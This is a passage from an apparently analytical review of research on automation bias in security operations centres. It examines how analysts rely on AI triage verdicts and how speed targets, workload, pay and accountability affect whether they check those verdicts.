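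The review time needed to find each malicious email the agent missed depends on the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that are malicious. If the agent caught 95% of malicious emails instead of 80%, each find would take about eight hours. If it still caught 80% but only 5% of emails were malicious, each would take a little over five hours. In both cases, closing emails labelled "benign" without review becomes easier to defend, if the organisation knows which case applies.

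The third row suggests an option that Bono did not test. An analyst who reviewed a random fifth of the "benign" emails without seeing the verdicts would need about seven hours and should find about four of the 24 misses. The SOC would also learn roughly how often its agent was wrong, which it cannot do if nobody reads those emails.

### AI and evidence-gathering in working SOCs

Bono's analysts knew they were taking part in a study and had no employer's network to protect. Banstola and colleagues recorded how six experienced analysts used an AI assistant on 108 real tickets in the university SOC described earlier. They compared the assistant's draft of each report with the version the analyst filed.

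The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, and often nearly all of it. They were more selective about its judgements, keeping the assistant's verdict on 67% of tickets and deleting its recommended action on 34 tickets, while leaving most of the evidence in place. The published counts show where the verdicts changed.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
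|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious, and overturned no "benign" verdicts. Bono's results would predict this pattern, but careful analysts would also produce it if all 38 benign verdicts were right. Nearly all alerts at such a SOC are harmless, and nobody independently rechecked these tickets. The table therefore shows how often analysts overrode the assistant, but not how many of its errors they missed.

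Analysts changed seven tickets from "malicious" to "benign", and the researchers thought that only one of these was clearly the assistant's mistake. In that case, the alert had mentioned a known piece of malware as background information, and the assistant wrote its report as though the malware were on the computer, despite finding no trace of it there. The other six tickets could have been classified either way. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts treated this as a reason to close the ticket while the assistant did not.

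On another ticket, the assistant named a suspicious web address that it had made up. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered the error by asking where it came from. Analysts rarely asked this kind of question in the transcripts. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the assistant no message after the opening request.

Analysts hardly used the assistant until it supplied screenshots. In its first four weeks, they ran three tickets through it, partly because they did not trust written summaries of search results. One analyst repeated every search by hand. The researchers then made the assistant attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Over the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

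Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts trust what they can verify. That is a fair reading, but a screenshot only proves what a search returned. In the malware example, the conclusion would still have been wrong even with a genuine screenshot of the malware's entry in a threat database. Screenshots could even make such an error easier to accept, because they make the report look better supported.

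The researchers also suggest that their observations ease the fear that analysts will trust AI too much, but the setting encouraged caution. Managers had chosen analysts with at least six months' experience, the researchers had told them to treat the output as advice, and the SOC had not officially approved the tool, so anyone who relied on it did so at their own risk. The researchers note that trust may change once managers approve such a tool. By the end of the study, one analyst said they no longer worked tickets without the tool.

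Usage logs suggest that many analysts ask AI for help with the evidence but make the decision themselves. Banstola and colleagues cite an analysis by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and wording their reports. If an analyst asks what a command does, a wrong answer can still mislead them, but it doesn't give them a verdict to accept.

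Analysts can skip checks even without an AI tool. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. The analysts had about three months' experience and no AI verdicts to use. The researchers had replayed ten attacks into the system so that some alerts would be genuine. They found that analysts often relied on assumptions about an alert without considering all the relevant evidence. An analyst who accepts an AI tool's verdict without opening the logs might therefore have skipped them even if the tool had not been there.

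Kersten and colleagues then built a tool to help analysts gather evidence for an investigation. In a second experiment, four other analysts carried out 36 investigations, and those who used the tool collected the relevant information on real attacks in fewer steps. Four people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that software can save effort by making evidence easier to reach, which directly addresses the skipped checks.

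### Early errors, false alarms and confident answers

An analyst's response to a wrong verdict may depend on how the tool has behaved before. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage a series of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Some participants checked less over the session, decided faster and rarely disagreed with the tool. Others met a misleading recommendation early, became suspicious and kept overriding the tool even after it had improved. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged.

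The evidence for lasting distrust is thin, though it would matter in practice, since an analyst who gave up on a tool in its first week might go on rejecting correct warnings for months. Malamas and Koutras do not say how many people took part or how large the effects were, and not all the participants were professional analysts. They also compare people who met an early error with people who did not, yet state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour. If so, the sceptical participants may have been the ones who noticed the error, and they might have been more careful from the start rather than changed by it.

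*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested a related question, the effect of experience with false alarms, more rigorously. Volunteers at a US university acted as junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible traveller" alerts. Half the alerts were false alarms for 25 of the volunteers, and 86% were for the other 26. The volunteers saw no AI verdict beyond the alert itself and never learned whether their answers were right.

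People who saw more false alarms were not clearly worse at spotting genuine alerts. The median participant in that group escalated 86% of genuine alerts, compared with 83% in the other group. The average was lower in the group with more false alarms, at 69% compared with 78%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer.

The groups differed most in precision, the share of escalated alerts that were genuine. The median was 80% in the group with fewer false alarms and 33% in the other. The base rate explains nearly all of this gap, though the paper presents it as a decline in analysts' performance. The second group had 43 false alarms to judge, compared with 25 in the first, and only seven genuine alerts. If its members had judged each alert exactly as the first group did, their precision would have been about 31%. Judging by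 the published averages, the first group correctly dismissed about 72% of false alarms and the second about 77%. Both groups were right about three-quarters of the time overall.

The experiment is therefore mild evidence against the idea that frequent false alarms make people careless, at least within an hour. It can't rule the idea out for a real SOC, where genuine attacks are much rarer than one alert in seven and a shift lasts all day. The paper cites an earlier phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock, which found that people detected fewer attacks when only 1% of emails were malicious.

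People may also be more likely to accept a tool's answers when it sounds confident. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave people without professional experience a chatbot to help them identify phishing emails (34 participants) or network intrusions (24 participants). With its help, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted definite answers, right or wrong, more readily than tentative ones. This matches what Malamas and Koutras describe.

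The study is more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating rates. Each person judged only three emails, or two samples of network traffic, with the chatbot's help. In the intrusion task, everyone worked without the chatbot first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The researchers also instructed the intrusion chatbot to treat every event as potentially malicious until the evidence showed otherwise. Those instructions should reduce missed attacks even among users who simply follow the chatbot's suggestions.

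### What analysts say about themselves

Interviews and surveys reach many more workplaces than experiments do, but they record what people believe or are willing to admit. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, and in almost every conversation over-reliance received the highest rating of five AI risks. The researchers had supplied the list, so practitioners might not have raised the subject themselves. A few admitted that they did not always verify a language model's output. One SOC manager said people might skip a review once because the tool has been working well, and then "skip it again and again".

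Most interviewees thought that a language model in a SOC should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. Bono's results partly support this preference, since analysts took longer over malicious emails and wrong "malicious" verdicts seemed to mislead them less than wrong benign ones. But SOCs buy these tools to reduce the number of alerts that analysts must check, and because real attacks are rare, a tool that flags everything doubtful soon produces more alerts than anyone can check.

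Practitioners disagreed about who is most at risk. They said that analysts with less expertise are more inclined to trust automated suggestions, and some argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors. But many also thought the models help junior staff most. If both are true, the people who gain most from the tool are also the least able to catch its mistakes. Bono's trial does not settle the question, because it does not report how often analysts at each level of experience accepted the wrong verdicts. Analysts in the trial with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors, perhaps because juniors spend more of their day on reported phishing.

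Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday of the University of Tulsa have written the most about automation bias in SOCs, but none of their work measures how often analysts accept wrong verdicts. For their 2024 review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, they screened 599 articles and analysed 48. They found that researchers mostly wanted to keep people involved in decisions, and they drew up guidelines for tools that would discourage over-reliance. A second paper, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), recommends, among other things, assessing how well the automation performs and training analysts in how it works.

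The review advises designers to tell analysts how reliable a tool is and to have the tool justify its recommendations. Bono's trial in effect did both. The aware group knew that about one "benign" verdict in 20 was wrong and had a written explanation for each verdict, but still missed far more of the wrongly cleared emails than the unaided control group did. Bono had no group that saw the verdicts alone, so analysts might have done even worse without that information.

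In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about how they would like to divide work between people and automation at two stages of handling an incident. The analysts preferred tasks to be entirely human or fully automated rather than shared. Most practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study, however, wanted AI to assist them. The two studies used different questions and participants, so their findings need not conflict. For example, an analyst may be happy for AI to write an entire report but not want to share a decision with it.

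If the survey is right, many analysts would probably like Bono's arrangement, in which the agent handles "benign" emails alone and people handle the rest. They may like checking verdicts much less, and most of the evidence on automation bias concerns that job. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also said that conditions such as fatigue, heavy workloads and time pressure make careful checking less likely. These are opinions about causes, and neither the interviews nor Bono's trial, where everyone's pay depended partly on speed, can test them.

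## Why might speed targets make analysts accept automated verdicts?

A speed target can make analysts accept more verdicts because time spent checking a ticket counts against them. Less directly, busy people may stop watching for errors from a tool that rarely makes them, and they may follow its verdicts because doing so is easier to defend afterwards. The case for each explanation rests mainly on arithmetic, formal models and research outside security.

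### How many verdicts can an analyst check?

Suppose an analyst has a 480-minute shift and needs 1 minute to accept a verdict or 10 minutes to check it. Ten minutes is realistic, since analysts at the university SOC estimated that a routine ticket takes 8 to 20 minutes. An analyst who closes N alerts and checks C of them spends 10C + (N − C) minutes. If this work fills the shift, C = (480 − N)/9.

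| Alerts to close | Average time per alert | Alerts the analyst can check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 minutes | 40 | 33% |
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 31 | 16% |
| 400 | 1.2 minutes | about 9 | 2% |

A target for average time to close has the same effect as a target for tickets closed. An analyst who must average 2.4 minutes per alert can check about one in six, however long the shift is.

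Without either target, the analyst could check 48 alerts and leave the rest in the queue. That might be no safer, because an attack could be among the unopened alerts.

Analysts can also choose which verdicts to check, and checking the nine most doubtful may catch more errors than checking 31 at random. Faster checks would also help. If each check took 3 minutes, the analyst could check all 120 alerts, 140 of 200, or 40 of 400.

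This arithmetic gives only the maximum number of checks. An analyst with time for 40 may make only ten, depending on how much they value each check.

### When is a check worth the effort?

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or works out the answer alone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this model to explain over-reliance.

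In their version, P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the person is right after doing the work. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and doing the work costs λ in time or mental effort. On average, the two choices are worth:

Accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Checking: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

A person who wants the higher value accepts when the first line is at least as large as the second. Collecting terms gives P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ, and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

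P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is how much better off the person is with a right answer than a wrong one. When this sum is large, effort matters less.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, an analyst is right 95% of the time after checking, and γ + β = 1. Checking adds 5 percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.05 to the analyst. If the effort of checking takes away 0.02, the analyst accepts a verdict only when the AI's chance of being right is at least 0.93, and so checks this one. If the effort takes away 0.08, the threshold drops to 0.87, and the analyst accepts the AI's verdict even though checking would be more accurate.

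Bansal and colleagues plot a more extreme case, in which the person is never wrong but doing the work costs half of what a right answer earns. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, even this person would accept any recommendation with at least a 75% chance of being right.

A speed target raises λ because time spent checking one alert is lost to others. Holstein and colleagues created the same kind of cost with a five-minute limit in their experiment on bonuses for independent answers. In the time-budget example, checking takes nine minutes longer than accepting a verdict, enough time to close nine more tickets. Suppose the effort alone costs 0.02, so the analyst would normally check. If the target makes each closed ticket worth more than about 0.0033, or a three-hundredth of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, losing nine of them pushes the total cost above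 0.05, and the analyst accepts the verdict.

Checking is also less worthwhile when errors may go undiscovered. An analyst is penalized only if someone finds the mistake, so the expected penalty is β multiplied by the chance of discovery. An undiscovered mistake also earns the same credit as a correct closure. If one wrong closure in ten is discovered, the difference in payoff between a correct and a wrong closure falls from 1 to 0.1, and a check is worth making only if it costs less than 0.005. Holstein and colleagues do not include discovery in their model, but it matters in a SOC because a closed alert may get no further review.

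The AI's confidence can vary from one alert to the next, so a speed target should affect some verdicts more than others. In the worked case, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.08 lowers the analyst's threshold for accepting a verdict from 93% confidence to 87%. The analyst would still accept the most confident verdicts and check the most doubtful ones, but would stop checking those with confidence between 87% and 93%, which are wrong 7% to 13% of the time.

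Holstein and colleagues call it a misalignment when people, to save effort, accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. That standard is too strict for a SOC, because analysts' time also costs the employer money. In the earlier example of a million alerts, about one "benign" verdict in 330,000 was wrong. At ten minutes per check, finding each of those errors would take about 30 years of one analyst's working time, so a careful employer might also choose to accept most of the verdicts. The analyst's choice becomes a problem when their incentives differ from the organisation's. A speed target can make checking a greater burden for the analyst than for the employer, and the analyst faces no penalty for a missed attack that nobody traces.

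In the model, people know their own accuracy and the AI's stated confidence is reliable. Analysts often know neither how accurate they are nor how likely the AI is to be right. P_H is also fixed in the model, although haste may lower it. If a rushed check is right only 90% of the time, it is no better than the AI's verdict in the worked case. Analysts may also have motives besides money and targets. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that career prospects, colleagues and professional commitment matter at work, and an analyst who cares about catching intruders may check despite the target.

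### Do speed targets favour "benign" verdicts?

Closing an alert is usually quicker than escalating it, because to escalate, the analyst has to write a report that another analyst can act on. A speed target therefore gives analysts a reason to close alerts, whatever the tool's verdict.

| Tool's verdict | Quickest way to finish | Does the analyst follow the tool? | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
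| Benign | Close the alert | Yes | Closing an attack that the tool missed |
| Malicious | Close the alert | No | Closing an attack that the tool caught |

Speed targets could therefore make analysts rely too much on "benign" verdicts and too little on "malicious" ones. Low base rates add to the temptation to dismiss warnings. In the same million-alert illustration, only 0.8% of "malicious" verdicts were right, so an analyst who closed all of those alerts unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every attack the tool had caught.

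In Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that counting tickets or timing their closure may push analysts to close alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. He also objects to measuring a SOC like an IT service desk, according to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*. Service desk customers will complain if a ticket is closed while their computer still doesn't work, but an intruder won't report an alert that was wrongly closed. Chismon's warning is an expert's judgement, and neither report gives data on how often analysts behave this way.

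Chismon does favour one speed measure, the time a SOC takes to detect and respond to attacks, and suggests using simulated attacks to measure it. Analysts can't improve this time by quickly dismissing alerts if one of those alerts came from the simulated attack.

Local procedure also affects which verdicts a speed target encourages analysts to accept. If a site stops timing an alert when an analyst escalates it, but requires a written reason for closing it, escalation may be the quickest choice. A speed target would then encourage analysts to accept "malicious" verdicts and send more false alarms to tier 2. In Bono's trial, wrong "benign" verdicts had the larger effect, which fits the more usual pattern of closing being quicker, although the trial did not isolate the effect of speed.

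### Divided attention and rare errors

Besides skipping checks that take too long, analysts may fail to notice errors that they would have been willing to look for. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated aids, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

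An analyst with a speed target is in a similar position. While one ticket is open, the next is waiting, a colleague may be asking about an earlier one, and the analyst still has a report to write. These tasks all require action, whereas a ticket with a verdict already looks finished. The analyst might open the logs and still overlook a login from an unfamiliar device.

Rare errors make this worse because analysts get almost no practice at finding them. If one "benign" verdict in 330,000 were wrong, an analyst who closed 200 such alerts per shift would see a wrong one about every seven years, and might never find out. Every other check would confirm that the tool was right. This may help explain Lyell and Coiera's finding that consistently accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors.

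Larger penalties would prevent fewer of these errors than the accept-or-check model predicts, because the analyst has not decided to take a risk. But attention cannot be the whole explanation, since some researchers have found automation bias in people doing only one task.

### Fear of blame

Analysts may also follow a tool because a mistake looks worse when the tool had recommended the right decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this motive in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing a defendant or granting bail. A mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it goes against the algorithm's recommendation.

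In triage, escalating an alert is safer than closing it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for escalating a harmless alert and 99 for closing an attack. Without a recommendation, an analyst should close an alert if the chance of an attack is at most 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Now suppose the tool labels the alert malicious, and closing an attack against its advice adds a penalty of 100. The limit falls to 1/(1 + 99 + 100), or 0.5%. An analyst with good reason to put the chance at 0.8% would then escalate the alert, although closing it would be better for the SOC.

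The same thing can happen with a "benign" verdict. If needlessly escalating an alert against the tool's advice carries an extra penalty of 1, the limit rises to 2/101, or about 2%, and the analyst closes some alerts that deserve escalation. But McLaughlin and Spiess expect the extra penalty to be larger when someone makes a risky decision against advice to take the safe option. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. Fear of blame should therefore mainly make analysts accept "malicious" verdicts, which a speed target may encourage them to dismiss.

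Experiments on medical liability support this asymmetry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore raised the share who blamed the radiologist by much more than agreeing with a mistaken one lowered it.

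When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. If managers reacted the same way, publishing a triage tool's error rate could make them more likely to excuse an analyst's mistake, even when the analyst had simply accepted the tool's verdict.

Following an AI's advice does not always protect someone from blame. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people (American adults, German adults and a smaller group of German physicians) to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting its advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. When it had recommended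 a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to count as different. Both German groups showed the same pattern. By analogy, a "benign" verdict may offer an analyst little protection if the SOC's written procedure says to escalate that kind of alert.

The pressure to work fast can also conflict with the fear of blame when people decide whether to check a verdict. Michael Bernstein, who led the study at Brown, told AJMC (2026) that having radiologists read images twice takes longer but lowers their liability if they miss something. Chismon describes analysts who have to click "false positive" as fast as possible while being "shamed for missing real attacks". However, SOC managers may assign blame differently from jurors, and none of these experiments measured how managers do it.

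### How could researchers tell these explanations apart?

The explanations lead to different predictions about what analysts look at and which changes would help.

| Test | If checking costs too much | If attention is the problem | If analysts fear blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record what analysts do before accepting a wrong verdict | They leave the evidence unopened | They leave it unopened, or open it and overlook the clue | They see the clue and follow the tool anyway |
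| Tighten the speed target | They close more alerts unchecked, whatever the verdict | They miss more errors in both kinds of verdict | They still escalate most "malicious" verdicts |
| Make the evidence much quicker to check | They accept far fewer wrong verdicts | They accept somewhat fewer | Little changes |
| Penalise mistakes equally, whether or not the tool agreed | Little changes | Little changes | They follow the tool less often |

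Analysts might leave a log unopened because checking it would take too long or because they have become complacent. Raising the reward for accuracy would help distinguish these causes. Analysts who were skipping checks to save time should then check more, especially when the tool is only moderately confident. Complacent analysts should improve less, and their errors should depend more on how long the tool has gone without an obvious mistake.

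Researchers could test for fear of blame by asking analysts for an opinion that their managers will never see. If an analyst privately thinks an alert is harmless but escalates it because the tool labels it "malicious", the analyst has noticed the evidence and had time to consider it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also predicts that analysts would rely more on their own judgement when the tool returns a neutral "don't know", because that result removes the extra penalty for disagreeing with the tool.

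A test of speed targets also has to keep the workload the same. Analysts with 400 alerts have less time for each than analysts with 120, so they will check fewer even if nobody measures their speed. Researchers could give two groups the same 40 alerts and a full shift, which is enough time to check every one, and rank only one group on speed. If that group checked less, the target would be the likely cause.

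## What do studies find when workload, time limits, pay or accountability change?

Time limits tend to make people worse at telling right automated advice from wrong, and putting money at stake makes them follow wrong advice less often. The evidence on workload and accountability is mixed. None of these studies involved security analysts. Most participants were online workers or students, although a few studies looked at pathologists, pilots and staff who screen reports of child abuse.

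### Workload

In a laboratory study, people relied more on an algorithm when they had more work waiting. Participants in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2025) made recommendations to customers, who arrived either slowly or quickly. Some had a good algorithm to advise them, some a poor one and some none. According to the University of Michigan's news release about the research, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, roughly 400 people took part.

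Participants were more willing to take the advice when the load was high, with customers arriving quickly, and when the algorithm was good. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the good one made better recommendations and those with the poor one made slightly worse ones. Everyone stood to gain from working faster, but advice made people faster than unaided participants only when the algorithm was good and the load was high. Taking advice may not save time, because people can spend a long time deciding whether to take it.

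The participants with a heavy load and a good algorithm worked especially fast in later rounds, when they increasingly accepted its advice by default. They behaved much like analysts who have stopped checking. But much of their extra reliance was probably justified because the advice was good, so the experiment shows that load increases reliance but does not show that it increases over-reliance.

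The results with the poor algorithm are more worrying for a SOC. Analysts with a long queue and a mediocre tool could follow the tool more and make slightly worse decisions without clearing the queue any faster.

Evidence from a real workplace is harder to interpret. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an unpublished manuscript, analyses 40,647 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect that a US county received between 2017 and 2022. A predictive model gave each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A screener then recommended whether to investigate, and a supervisor decided.

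The researchers found that staff departed from the model more often when the agency had very few or very many open cases than when it had a moderate number. Staff investigated more low-scoring reports when few cases were open and rejected more high-scoring ones when many were open.

The U-shape is uncertain, though. The published coefficients put the bottom of the U at about 2,130 open cases, just above the agency's range of 1,637 to 2,129 over the period. If that estimate is right, departures became rarer as the caseload grew, much as Snyder and colleagues' results would predict. But the researchers rounded the coefficients so heavily that the bottom could be anywhere from about 1,820 to 2,570 cases.

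Their measure of departures is also rough. They counted a score of 15 or more as advice to investigate and anything lower as advice not to, and by that standard staff departed from the advice on 36% of reports. But the agency's own rules called for an investigation if the score was above 17 and a child was 16 or younger, and suggested rejecting a report if the score was 11 or lower and every child was at least 12. On reports that met neither rule, staff saw a score but no recommendation, so in some of the counted departures there was no recommendation to override.

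The number of reports arriving in a day, which is closer to an analyst's queue than the agency's total caseload is, had no detectable effect on departures. However, the researchers tested daily reports only for a straight-line relationship, so they would have missed a U-shaped one.

The evidence is clearer that busier staff investigated less. The published coefficients imply that a report with a 50% chance of being investigated would have about a 43% chance if there were 100 more open cases, and about a 48.5% chance if there were 20 more reports that day. This fits the prediction that analysts under pressure will close alerts whatever the tool's verdict.

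The manuscript presents the adjustment as sensible because the model does not account for workload and investigations took longer when more were open. That may be right, but the manuscript reports only an overall rate of missed cases, 2.28%, so it is unclear whether staff missed more cases by rejecting more reports when they were busy.

### Time limits

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested deadlines and penalties on 302 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI's answer and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the 24 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

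Each participant judged eight reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer. On another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. On the remaining eight, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

About a third of the participants saw only the AI's answer. Another third also saw coloured highlighting on the words that pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", and the rest saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The table shows how the penalty and the time limit changed behaviour compared with the plain bonus. "Taking right advice" means switching to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer, and "resisting wrong advice" means keeping a right first answer when the AI was wrong.

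| Explanation | Penalty: taking right advice | Penalty: resisting wrong advice | Time limit: taking right advice | Time limit: resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | 6% lower | Little change | Lower |
| Highlighted words | Higher | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Written by ChatGPT | 5% lower | 8% lower | Lower | Lower |

The only statistically significant changes were in the bottom row, though the 5% fall there was not significant. With ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit led people to accept fewer of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. If the time limit had only made them copy the AI more, they would have accepted more of both.

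Participants spent about 30 seconds on a review without a time limit and about 20 seconds with one. On average they hurried more than they had to, so lack of time is not an obvious explanation. One wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". The kind of task and the number of reviews stayed the same, and only the reward for speed changed. The experiment supports the idea that a speed target can do harm even when people have about as much time as they normally take.

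ChatGPT's explanations had helped participants when they were not under pressure, and much of the fall came from losing that benefit. Triage tools that explain their verdicts may likewise help analysts less when a SOC hurries them. But the task was so hard that participants did little better than guessing, and an AI that is right half the time doesn't help people who cannot spot its errors. Analysts can recognise many attacks unaided, so rushing could hurt their performance more, but they also have more reason to trust their own judgement.

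Experts also relied more on an AI when rushed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first did this alone, then repeated it two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds, though the experts could still answer after the time ran out.

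On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but the scale may exaggerate it. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a second paper on the same experiment, points out that this type of measure captures how far an estimate moved but not in which direction. Rushed people probably give less consistent estimates, which could raise the score even if they gave the AI no more weight. In a separate statistical model in the same paper, the AI also had more influence under the countdown, though the experts' own earlier estimates still counted for slightly more.

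The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7% with or without it, but under the countdown these errors left their final estimates further from the truth. The AI still improved accuracy overall, and it helped more under the countdown, where it offset some of the harm that time pressure had done to unaided estimates.

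*Stuck on Suggestions* cites one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. The difference may depend on the task, because accepting advice saves time only if reading it is quicker than doing the work. A person who already has an answer in mind may save more time by ignoring the advice.

### Money at stake

The 80-cent penalty hardly changed people's accuracy, although Haduong and Smith had expected it to make them use the AI better. People took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but perhaps extra thought is little help to people who are close to guessing.

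Money had a clearer benefit in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five online experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose questions that a language model nearly always got wrong.

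In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The sums were small, but a participant could gain or lose more than the base payment of 30 pence. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI advice, no money at stake | AI advice, money at stake |
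|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payments (843 people) | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders (853 people) | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Money raised the share of correct answers in all three experiments among people with AI advice, but only in the first among people without it. One sentence in the paper mistakenly places the benefit where advice was unavailable, but the paper's tables and its other descriptions agree with the results reported here.

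Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that having money at stake led people to override the advice more often. They infer this from the correct answers, because following the advice would nearly always have produced a wrong answer. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake also asked for it less often. They requested it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions in one experiment and 4.53 in the other, compared with 5.44 and 5.27 for those without.

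The experiment with automatic advice most closely resembles a ticket that opens with the verdict already on screen. Money doubled the share of correct answers among participants who received that advice. Participants may have looked some answers up, which the researchers did not record. But people without advice had the same reason to look answers up, and money did not improve their accuracy in that experiment.

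Most of the harm from automatic advice remained when people had money at stake. People who saw the advice gave wrong answers to about 92% of the questions with no money at stake and 79% with money at stake, compared with 38% and 34% for people without advice. The main reason for the gap is that people without advice often admitted that they did not know. With money at stake, they did so on 39% of questions, compared with 7% for people who saw the advice.

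These results also don't show that money makes people better at spotting errors. The AI was almost never right, so any kind of distrust would have raised a participant's score. With a tool that is usually right, the same distrust would lead people to reject correct verdicts. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, where the AI was right half the time and distrust alone could not help, the penalty brought no clear gain. The comparison is imperfect because their participants already earned a bonus for each correct answer before the penalty applied.

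Both experiments paid people for correct answers, whereas Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for independent ones. Even so, financial incentives rarely stop people from relying too much on AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people followed a mistaken AI and became more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

### Accountability

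If people check less because they hand responsibility to the aid, holding them accountable for their results may help. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a flight simulation published in 2000. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that participants checked automated recommendations more and showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues also say that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces commission errors.

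Neither paper lists accountability for speed among the kinds of accountability that helped, so a manager who reviews how quickly each analyst closes alerts has no reason to expect the same benefit.

Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots, who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, completed simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. The researchers found a difference only when they later compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

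In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of participants and also linked lower automation bias to perceiving oneself as accountable. But that perception may not be what makes people careful, since a pilot who checks instruments by habit probably also takes responsibility for the flight.

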